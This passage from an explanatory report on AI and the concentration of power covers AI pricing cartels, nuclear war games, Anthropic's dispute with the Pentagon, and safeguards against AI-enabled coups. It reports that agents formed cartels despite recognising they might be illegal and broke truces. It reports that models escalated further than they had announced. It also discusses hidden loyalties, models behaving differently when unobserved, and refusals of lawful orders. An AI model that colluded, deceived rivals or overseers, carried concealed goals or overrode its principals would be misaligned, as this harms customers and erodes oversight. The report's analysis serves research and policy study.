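| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini and two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Claude and two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

The figure for GPT is negative because its firms' prices drifted so high that they lost customers and earned less than they would have under competition.

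Claude and Gemini kept most of the monopoly profit in markets with as many sellers as those in which people had never colluded. The comparison is loose because the people chose how much to produce and the models chose prices, but it is a reason not to assume that four AI sellers will compete. Markets that mixed models were not, as a group, significantly more competitive than markets where every seller was the same model, though the market with one of each model came close to the competitive price.

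The firms in Lee's markets kept prices high, but they did not seem to act much like a disciplined cartel. After the first 30 rounds, Claude and Gemini firms that were newly undercut by a rival lowered their own price in the next round only about one time in five. A firm that cut its price to 1.50 while the others charged the monopoly price would have earned 0.34 a round instead of 0.20, with little risk of retaliation. Habit probably explains part of the result. Every Gemini firm opened at 3.00 and every Claude firm at 2.50, and both soon stopped adjusting. Four of the 20 all-Gemini markets settled at the opening price of 3.00, where each firm made less than half the competitive profit. Customers pay the same whether habit or strategy keeps prices up, but a new competitor could disrupt a habit more easily than a strategy.

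Some firms did take advantage of the others' high prices. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini pulled prices up but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged slightly less. In *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026), GPT-4 ran five firms of different sizes. The largest firms held back output, which kept prices above the competitive level, while the smallest firm produced more and sold at the high price. The others did not punish the smallest firm enough to stop it.

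### Simulated vending machines

The agents in the pricing experiments had no way to talk to each other, but those in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation by the AI testing company Andon Labs, can email their rivals, trade with them and send them money. Each model runs a vending machine at the same location as its rivals for a simulated year, and is scored only on its final bank balance.

Several Claude models have tried to fix prices in Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, a business simulation. In February 2026 Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had formed a cartel. According to Claude World, it recruited all three competitors, including another Claude model and Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Claude Fable 5 was the only one of three models to start price collusion in the Arena, and that it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs of the company's other business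 simulations. Fable 5 also planned to make one competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate that competitor's prices, which is closer to dominance than to collusion.

The agents often broke their agreements. In July 2026 Claude Opus 5 competed in a vending simulation against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models knew that their rivals were AI systems, but false names hid which was which. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. GPT-5.6 Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200, according to the Japanese technology site TechFeed.

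TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that, over all the runs, Opus 5 went back on 11 truces, while GPT did so twice and Kimi once. Opus 5 recognised that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, but it later returned to similar schemes, including proposals to divide up products.

We cannot tell from the bank balances how far prices rose above the competitive level, or how much customers gained when the truces collapsed. But these agents were able and willing to form cartels, even when they could see that doing so might be illegal. Their cartels were fragile, as cartels usually are, because each member could profit by cheating.

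### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London tested how models behave when they can threaten each other. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played games as the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, 21 games in all. On every turn, both sides announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do, without seeing the other's choice. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

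At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95% of the games. In 76%, a model threatened strategic strikes, which could destroy a country. All-out war was rare: Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, because the simulation sometimes replaced an action with a harsher one to imitate mistakes and misunderstandings.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had announced about three quarters of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude's record in minor confrontations would have misled a rival about how it acted in more serious ones. It did what it had announced 84% of the time in minor confrontations, but at the middle levels of escalation it went further than it had announced 70% of the time.

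No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. The mildest action any of them chose was to return to the starting position. After one side threatened or used nuclear weapons, the other reduced its level of force only 25% of the time. Two copies of GPT-5.2 trusted each other's signals and avoided nuclear use for all 40 turns. Two copies of Claude also regarded each other as highly credible, but their game reached nuclear use by the fourth turn.

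Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour. It lost all four open-ended games against other models, mostly because it held back, but won six of the eight games with a deadline. In one game it mostly showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a large nuclear attack on the 19th, just before time ran out. Cartels also tend to fail when their members know which round will be the last, because nobody can punish cheating in that round afterwards.

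The rules of Payne's game encouraged escalation. The side that took the harsher action gained territory in proportion to how much harsher it was, and a large enough gain won the game. The descriptions of the two leaders also stressed the need to look strong, and some scenarios included a warning that an opportunity might not return. A model that escalated may have been playing this game well, so its escalation is weak evidence of how it would advise a real government. Payne also notes that 21 games are too few for firm statistics, and that the games with deadlines used different scenarios from those without.

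A much larger study found less use of nuclear weapons. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions based on 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. The models recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons in 8% to 23% of their answers to the escalation questions. Gemini recommended actual use most often, but only 1.9% of the time. It was also the most likely to recommend no escalation.

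These results conflict less than they seem to. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, so the two sides together made about 31 choices per game. If the chance of nuclear use were 1.9% per choice, about 45% of games would still include it. The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the remaining difference, and the presence of an opponent who could strike back may also explain much of it.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues asked each question five times with the options in a different order, and a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43% of the escalation prompts. A government consulting such a model could therefore get different advice if it listed the same options in another order. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues also review earlier war games in which most models escalated,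 often suddenly, and one in which models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

### What would carry over to AI holders

AI agents can raise prices without any agreement for a court to find. The plaintiffs in *Buist* could point to public statements by the companies' leaders, but customers of Lee's four Claude firms would have had no message between competitors to show a judge. Owners might not know what their agents are doing either. When Fish and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said it would not. Daniel Glad, a Justice Department official whom Fish and colleagues quote, has warned businesses that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

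AI holders would probably each use their own models, so their situation is closer to Lee's mixed markets than to the markets with four copies of one model. Smaller businesses will often rent the same few models, and may charge high prices together as a result. There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory, though from older software. Lee cites research which found that where two German petrol stations competed locally, margins rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had.

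The contrast between the market and crisis experiments partly reflects how researchers designed them. Two sellers can both gain from high prices because customers pay them, and customers were not players in any of these experiments. In Payne's game, one side could gain only what the other lost. Those who control advanced AI will face both kinds of situation, sometimes with the same rival. None of these experiments gave the agents a shared limit that protected outsiders, such as a cap on dangerous research, and tested whether they would punish one another for breaking it.

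The experiments also left out the owners, who could forbid collusion, pay the fines for it or overrule a threat. Instructions from owners might help, since Keppo and colleagues found that telling GPT-5-mini to avoid collusion affected its behaviour. But Lee describes another 2026 study, by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, in which outside enforcement reduced collusion between two AI firms and a written ban did not. An owner who profits from high prices also has little reason to issue a ban or check that it works.

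Governments have been clearer about nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including the United States and China, have said in some form that people will remain in control of any decision to use them. Under those statements, an AI system could still choose which options a president sees, or recommend one of them.

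## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic would not let the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, use its Claude models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The American government rejected these limits in early 2026, although it has said that people will stay in control of nuclear weapons. It responded by trying to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. The dispute is the clearest test so far of whether AI companies can check a government, because Anthropic's competitors had to decide within days whether to support it or take its place.

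### Two refusals

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months, and in July 2025 the two signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Google and xAI won similar agreements that month, and OpenAI had won one in June.

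Anthropic's terms let the Pentagon use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these two limits. It could not see what the military asked Claude to do, and could not change or switch off a model once the military had installed it.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its restrictions on autonomous killing and surveillance. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough to kill autonomously, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, it argued that Congress had written the existing laws without AI in mind, and better models would make that problem worse.

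For example, American agencies can buy people's location records from data brokers without a warrant. If an analyst needs an hour to reconstruct one person's movements from these records, covering 100 million people would take 50,000 analysts a full year. The cost of hiring them has protected the public in practice, and AI would largely remove that cost.

In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" into every AI contract. On 24 February he told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were "understandable", but that many other Pentagon suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too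 dangerous to use and the second that it is too important to do without. Amodei refused on 26 February. He had already offered several times to help the military move to another supplier.

### What the government barred

On the afternoon of 27 February, before the deadline, Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and some others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing business with the company. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two different laws. As the law firm Jones Walker explains, challenges under one of those laws go straight to an appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic had to sue in two places.

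| Measure | What it barred | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Trump's order | All federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology | Lin blocked agencies from carrying it out |
| Hegseth's order to contractors | Any company that works with the military from doing any business with Anthropic | Lin struck it down |
| Designation under a defence procurement law (section 3252) | Anthropic from supplying the military's national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor | Lin struck it down |
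| Designation under a 2018 supply-chain security law (section 4713) | Claude from the Pentagon's systems and from contractors' work for the Pentagon | The appeals court upheld it, and Anthropic has asked for a rehearing |

Hegseth's order to contractors had the widest effect. A company that made boots for the army and used Claude to answer customers' emails would have had to stop using Claude or stop supplying the army. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic expected the measures to cost it billions of dollars of revenue in 2026, while the contract at the centre of the dispute was worth at most about $100 million a year.

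Officials did not act as if they feared sabotage. Emil Michael, the under secretary who wrote the Pentagon's case against Anthropic, was also negotiating with the company. On 4 March, the day after the designation, he sent Amodei new contract wording and told him, "I think we are very close here." In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it.

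### Rival companies and their employees

*Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the breakdown. OpenAI accepted "all lawful purposes" as the general rule but said its models could not be used for mass domestic surveillance, to direct autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. It also said it would run its models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety software, and have its own security-cleared staff involved.

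These arrangements should make it easier for OpenAI to notice misuse than it was for Anthropic. But the contract's limit on weapons applied only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, so the Pentagon could loosen the limit by changing its own policy. Amodei told his staff that OpenAI's safeguards were "safety theater". Within days, after heavy criticism, OpenAI added a ban on intentional surveillance of Americans. According to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic*, Altman acknowledged the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

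Altman also opposed the punishment of Anthropic, calling it "a very bad decision" on 28 February and saying he hoped the Pentagon would reverse it. His company had meanwhile taken on work that made it easier for the Pentagon to manage without Anthropic, and other companies did the same. xAI had already accepted the Pentagon's standard, and in May the Pentagon announced agreements with several companies, including Google, Microsoft and Amazon, to use their AI on classified networks. By mid-May, Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) described Anthropic as unlike other model-makers in refusing "all lawful use".

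Microsoft gave Anthropic more practical help than OpenAI did. In a brief filed on 10 March, Microsoft (2026) asked Lin to suspend the designation for existing contracts so that the two sides could negotiate. Microsoft had a business reason to help, since it had built Claude into products it sold to the military. The Pentagon had given itself six months to stop using Claude but expected contractors to stop at once. Microsoft pointed out that the government had never publicly taken such action against an American company, and it cited OpenAI's deal as a sign that the Pentagon would negotiate.

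Microsoft also said that AI should not conduct domestic mass surveillance and that machines should not be able to start a war on their own. The second limit is much narrower than Anthropic's, because it would not rule out a drone that chooses whom to kill in an existing war. Microsoft did not argue that the government had violated Anthropic's freedom of speech.

Some employees of rival companies went further than their employers. Thirty-seven people at OpenAI and Google, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed a brief in a personal capacity. They defended both of Anthropic's refusals and called the government's response an arbitrary use of power. Nolan reports that nearly 900 employees of the two companies had also signed an open letter urging their leaders to refuse the same uses. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over the company's deal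 with the Pentagon.

The appeals court's opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (D.C. Circuit, 2026) lists fifteen briefs supporting Anthropic, from retired military officers, former judges and Catholic theologians, among others. No rival developer of advanced AI filed one in its own name. Some rivals belong to the trade associations that filed one of the briefs, so they could object without signing a brief themselves.

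### Why two courts disagreed

Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public, and the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no chance to respond beforehand. Michael's memo was strong evidence for the First Amendment finding, because he had written that the risk increased when Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

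Lin also found that the designation did not fit the law. Section 3252 covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system, and she saw no reason to expect secret sabotage from a supplier that had argued openly over a contract. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order to contractors. It also dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during an operation, and argued instead that the company might hide flaws in a later version.

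The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, reviewed only the designation under the 2018 law. In April it refused to suspend the designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against interfering with the military's supply of AI during a conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

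Part of the explanation is that the two laws define the risk differently. The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person", not just an adversary, may manipulate a product's design or operation. A company might do that with good intentions, by training its model to refuse certain tasks. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon reasonably feared this (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its reading, while Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

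The courts also judged the facts differently. The appeals court majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Lin looked at one such case, in which the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial version of Claude and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

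Judge Neomi Rao, who joined Katsas's opinion, called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the appeals court's May hearing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That is true of every large AI model, and the government had conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier than the others. So the case against Anthropic in particular depended on whether the Pentagon could trust the company.

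The two rulings conflict on the government's motive. The majority held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of Anthropic's views on regulating AI. Lin did not think the refusal alone explained the Pentagon's actions, because the government had said in a filing that it would have worried about secret changes to Claude whatever the contract allowed.

Hegseth's ultimatum supports the majority, since he told Anthropic that it could avoid the designation by accepting the term. But a dispute over military contracts does not explain why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop using Claude, or why contractors had to stop using it for unrelated work. Retaliation explains those measures better. Only Lin reviewed them, so she and the appeals court could both have been right about the measures each reviewed.

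They also disagreed about fairness. The majority found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion, which the Pentagon reconsidered and reaffirmed on 3 June, according to *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation* (Foretek, 2026). Lin thought the company should have had that chance before the government acted, because there was no emergency.

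Judge Karen Henderson dissented from the appeals court's ruling. She thought Anthropic did not meet the 2018 law's definition of a supply-chain risk. At the hearing, she had said she saw no evidence of malice and called the Pentagon's actions a "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or 'spectacular overreach'*).

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The case was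 still open in mid-November. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it, but under Lin's ruling Anthropic can still sell to other agencies and to the same contractors for other purposes.

### Whether anyone restrained the government

In the three-actor example from the start of the report, A tried to rob B, and C had to choose between helping B and accepting a share. In this dispute, the government was A, Anthropic was B, and OpenAI was C. Anthropic resisted, and OpenAI objected to the punishment but also took on classified work that Anthropic might have kept, much as C accepted a bribe from what A had taken from B.

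Anthropic was in a harder position than the victim in the example, because the government threatened only companies that refused its terms. In the example, C had reason to fear being next whatever it did, but OpenAI could make itself fairly safe by signing. Refusing would have immediately exposed OpenAI to the same punishment.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the punishment costs a company $2 billion and that replacing Anthropic is worth $200 million. Let *r* be the chance that the Pentagon backs down for good if OpenAI also refuses, and let *p* be the chance that it punishes OpenAI later if OpenAI signs. Refusing costs OpenAI an expected 2(1 − *r*) billion dollars. Signing brings in 0.2 billion but carries an expected loss of 2*p* billion. OpenAI therefore does better by refusing only if

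*p* > 0.1 + (1 − *r*).

*p* has to be above 60% if a joint refusal has a 50% chance of working, and above 20% even if the chance is 90%. A company that plans to go along with the Pentagon's future demands would probably put its own risk well below 20%.

A refusal by OpenAI alone might not have been enough either, since Google and xAI could also have replaced Anthropic. If each of the three had an independent 80% chance of refusing, the chance of all three refusing would have been only 51%. The competitors did not restrain the government, and by offering replacements they made it easier to punish Anthropic.

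Employees have had more success in changing what their own company does than what the government can buy. In 2018 protests by Google's staff contributed to its decision not to renew its work on Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage. Nolan notes that Amazon and Microsoft then took over the work. In 2026 OpenAI kept its deal despite the resignation and the open letter, though criticism from staff and the public probably helped bring about the added ban on surveillance. The employees' brief also helped in court, where Lin cited it as evidence that the punishment could discourage experts from discussing the dangers of AI.

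The government's pressure on Anthropic worked partly by frightening its business customers, but many consumers rewarded the company, and Claude became the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States that weekend. Having so many other customers also made it easier for Anthropic to refuse the Pentagon. The Pentagon contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue at the time, whereas a company that depended on military contracts could hardly have refused. There is little sign that public opinion influenced the Pentagon.

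The courts did the most to restrain the government. Lin stopped the wider boycott within a month, before most of the expected losses occurred. Her ruling protected Anthropic's right to criticise the government and sell to others, but it did not protect the public from the uses of AI that Anthropic had refused to allow. She stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose its AI supplier. Neither court decided whether AI surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons would be legal. Even if Anthropic won every remaining appeal, the Pentagon could still use another company's model for both.

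The quality of Anthropic's technology also gave it some protection. The government called the company a threat to national security, and within weeks was discussing Mythos with it. A company whose model is far better than any other is hard to replace, so its refusal carries more weight. Such a company's power over an elected government should also cause the most concern.

### The argument over a private veto

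Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, makes the same argument more carefully. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But he thinks it cannot become embedded in military systems and also keep a veto over lawful operations, because the people who decide how to fight should answer to voters.

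The best evidence for this view comes from Michael. He said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call them in real time for an exception to a red line. If enemy drones were two minutes away, a commander might not be able to wait for an answer. A model trained to refuse certain tasks could be worse, because the commander would have nobody to call. The appeals court's majority, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), worried that overly constrained models could shut down and cause military operations to fail.

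Voters can remove a president, and Congress can cut off money for a war, but neither can remove Amodei. Company leaders could also refuse the government for partisan reasons. Altman made a similar point when he said it is "bad for society" for companies to abandon democratic norms because they dislike who is in power. People who admire Anthropic's two refusals might not admire a company that refused to help a president they supported collect taxes or defend an ally.

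Anthropic's supporters can answer that refusing to sell something is not a veto when the buyer has other suppliers, as Hegseth said he did. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. He had also told the Pentagon before the ban that the company did not object to the one operation Michael accused it of questioning.

Winning an election also does not entitle a government to do whatever it likes to its citizens, and voters cannot easily judge surveillance they do not know about. Surveillance programmes used to need thousands of people, any of whom might refuse to take part or tell a journalist. If AI takes over that work, its supplier could be one of the few parties still able to refuse, through the terms it sets.

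But a few executives are a poor substitute for thousands of officials, and they protect only the people they choose to. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans but included no comparable ban for people elsewhere, whose communications American agencies could use Claude to analyse.

Much of this disagreement depends on how many suppliers there are. If one of several refuses, the government loses some convenience and the company loses some money, which hardly threatens democracy. If the only supplier refuses, or all of them refuse together, they can stop the government from going ahead. A refusal would protect citizens most in that case, and Thayer's objection would also be strongest.

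A joint refusal might break antitrust law too. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had agreed to stop defending poor clients until the city raised their fees. AI companies that refused on principle would have a better defence than those lawyers, but they would have to persuade a court that principle was their real motive.

Congress could avoid a private veto by writing the two limits into law. They would then bind the Pentagon whichever company it bought from, and voters could elect people to change them. Someone would still have to discover violations inside secret programmes. Anthropic would have struggled to do that, because it could not see what the military was asking Claude to do.

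## Proposals to spread AI across branches of government to prevent a coup

A central proposal of *AI-Enabled Coups: How a Small Group Could Use AI to Seize Power*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is to give AI to institutions that can check one another. A legislature that banned an AI surveillance programme, for instance, would still have to find out whether the government was running one in secret, and it could do that better with capable AI of its own. The report uses "coup" broadly, for an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group. The group's leader might be a general, the head of an AI company, or a president who removes the limits on his own power.

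### Why coups have needed many people

Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, discussed the report in episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025). Without AI, anyone staging a coup needs soldiers to occupy buildings and officials to carry out orders, and each of them can refuse, warn others or do the job badly. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could take over this work, which would leave nobody who could refuse.

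South Korea came close to losing its democracy in December 2024, and reluctant soldiers helped to save it. President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December and sent troops to the National Assembly. Staff blocked the doors with furniture while lawmakers climbed the fences. One commander later testified that Yoon had told him to drag the lawmakers out, which he did not do. By about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 lawmakers had voted to end martial law. They needed 151 votes, so soldiers could have blocked the result by keeping 40 of them out of the room, and machines that obeyed Yoon would probably have done so.

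A smaller group can also keep a secret more easily. Suppose each plotter has a 1% chance of exposing the plot, independently of the others. A plot of 1,000 people would stay secret about once in 23,000 attempts. With 100 people it would stay secret 37% of the time, and with 10 people 90% of the time.

Davidson and colleagues identify three risk factors. AI systems may be openly loyal to one person, as they would be if a president insisted that military AI obey him regardless of the law. Someone may also build hidden loyalties into AI systems during development, and an army might install those systems without knowing. Or a few people may have exclusive access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. Hacking could also make AI forces disloyal even if nobody built them to be. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a successful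 cyberattack can deprive a country of its military power and give the attacker control of it.

### Who would notice, and who could act

Most of the report's remedies divide power so no small group can use AI against everyone else unnoticed. Armed forces would buy AI from several developers, and no one person would direct enough of it to stage a coup. Developers would share their best capabilities with several independent institutions. They would also train their systems to refuse to help with a coup and let outsiders check those systems for hidden loyalties.

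| Check | Who could notice a breach | Who could act | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several developers supply the government | Rival developers, and officials who compare the systems | The armed forces, by relying on the other suppliers | Hours in an open attack, but months if a developer is secretly building a lead |
| Legislatures, courts and the opposition have their own AI | Their staff, if they can see government records | The legislature by voting, the courts by forbidding an action | Hours for a vote, weeks or months for an inquiry or lawsuit |
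| AI systems must follow the law | The system that receives an illegal order | The same system, by refusing | At once |
| Auditors with opposed interests test each system | Any of the auditors | Whoever can block the system's use | Before the system enters service |

Rulers have long used a version of the first check by balancing the army with separate guards and police forces. The political scientist Erica De Bruin found that these counterweights make coup attempts more likely to fail, but that creating a new one can lead officers who resent it to attempt a coup. A government that took military AI away from a dominant supplier might face a similar danger during the changeover.

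Using several suppliers also protects against a coup only if their models are independent of one another. If three developers each supplied a third of an army's drones, a hidden loyalty in one developer's model would give plotters only that third. But AI models can pick up traits from one another. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to prefer owls, but only when both had started from the same base model. Models that different developers built from the same open-weight model could come to share a hidden loyalty in much the same way.

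AI would help a legislature mostly by speeding up scrutiny. Suppose an inquiry obtains two million pages of military contracts and a person needs two minutes to read each page. Reading them all would take 33 people a year, whereas AI could do it in days. AI could not read documents that the executive withheld, so the legislature would also need a right to the records. It would also need a supply of AI that the executive could not cut off. In August 2025 Anthropic offered Claude to all three branches of the American government for $1, but through the General Services Administration, which is part of the executive. Congress could lose a service bought that way during a dispute with the executive, when it would need it.

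Courts are probably too slow to stop a coup in progress. Judge Lin suspended the boycott of Anthropic within a month, which is quick for a lawsuit, but Yoon's coup attempt lasted about six hours.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when those actions would benefit the people they work for. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) explains how the proposal builds on the law of agency, which governs people who act for others. A delivery driver who speeds because the boss is in a hurry is still breaking the law. If following orders excused employees from obeying the law, their employers could profit from crimes without committing any themselves. O'Keefe and colleagues worry that a government staffed by AI "henchmen", loyal to their chief and indifferent to the law,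 would have that advantage.

At least one developer has adopted part of this idea. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, instructs the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It gives the same reason as Davidson and colleagues, that such attempts have needed many people's cooperation. The instruction protects the public from Anthropic only while Anthropic keeps it, because the company can retrain Claude.

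*The Law-Following AI Framework* considers the legal side of the proposal workable but doubts that developers can make AI systems keep obeying the law. A model might obey the law during testing and break it when nobody is watching. It might also refuse lawful orders by mistake. If an army gave its systems 10,000 lawful orders a day and they refused one in a thousand, commanders would face ten refusals a day and would soon want to switch the safeguard off.

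Someone also has to decide what the law is. An AI system that deferred to the president's lawyers would do whatever they approved. If it interpreted the law itself, its developer would have shaped that interpretation, which revives the objection to giving a private company a veto over military operations. Human soldiers face a similar problem, and military law generally requires them to disobey only orders that are clearly illegal. AI systems could follow the same rule and send doubtful cases to a judge. This rule would have covered an order to drag lawmakers out of parliament, but it would do much less against a leader who took power through a series of steps that were each arguably legal.

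*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats the question of why AI agents should obey the law as the start of a new field, legal alignment, and calls it reckless to wait for a solution. Governments can easily begin by requiring in their own contracts that AI agents obey the law. The Pentagon already demands AI it can put to "any lawful use", so a system that refused only unlawful uses would meet its stated standard.

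### Auditors who distrust one another

An AI system with a hidden loyalty could pass every ordinary test of obedience, so Davidson and colleagues want auditors to examine the training data and code as well as the finished model. A 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic supports this proposal. The researchers trained a model to pursue a concealed objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the one that could only talk to the model failed.

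Auditors from opposing political parties would have little reason to hide a loyalty that helped the other side. Parties send their own observers to vote counts for a similar reason. Simply adding more auditors helps less, because they may all use the same method and miss the same things. If three auditors each have a 60% chance of finding a hidden loyalty, the chance that at least one finds it is 94% if they work independently, but stays close to 60% if they all miss the same things.

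The audit also has to cover the version in use. Transluce's current assessment at OpenAI lasts six weeks, so an army that updated its models every month would always be running a model that an audit of that length had not finished checking. An auditor who found a problem would also need the power to stop the army from using the system, and METR and the other evaluators inside AI companies do not have that kind of power.

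### One national project or several

Some people want to combine American AI development instead of dividing it. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum recount in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). The paper defines AGI as AI at least as good as the most competent people at every cognitive task.

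A single project would have advantages. The government could guard one set of models with military-grade security, and elected officials would be in charge of the project. It could also stop for safety work without an American competitor overtaking it. None of the companies that made the September pledge can count on that.

But the commission wanted the project in order to win a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a side that races alone gets 4 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, racing is better whatever the other side does. They reject the payoffs because racing also makes disaster more likely, even for the winner, and they think a country can influence whether its rivals race. A national project announced as a race might therefore provoke rivals into racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum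 also count misuse by whoever controls AGI among the catastrophic risks.

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging Western AGI projects, mainly because it would concentrate power. They were less sure about security, since a single project would be better defended but would also attract more determined attacks. The coups report likewise advises governments to avoid centralising unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and to build protection against a coup into any central project.

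Having several projects is not automatically safer than having one, because each has leaders who might try to seize power. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the leaders of each project will try. With one project and nobody able to stop them, the chance of a successful seizure is 5%. With three projects, the chance of at least one attempt is about 14%, so the public is safer only if the other projects or the government would stop an attempt more than about 65% of the time. They might well do so while the projects are closely matched, but it is much harder to be confident they would if AI research is speeding up and one project is six months ahead.

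The choice also depends on whether the extra security requires a merger. The government could help several companies protect their models, or house the models in one guarded facility while each company kept control of its own models. Either option would provide much of the extra security without putting every model under the same leader.

### Who decides inside Anthropic

Competing companies are a weak safeguard if one or two people control each one. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Anthropic divides control among more people, and its share listing in 2026 made the arrangement public.

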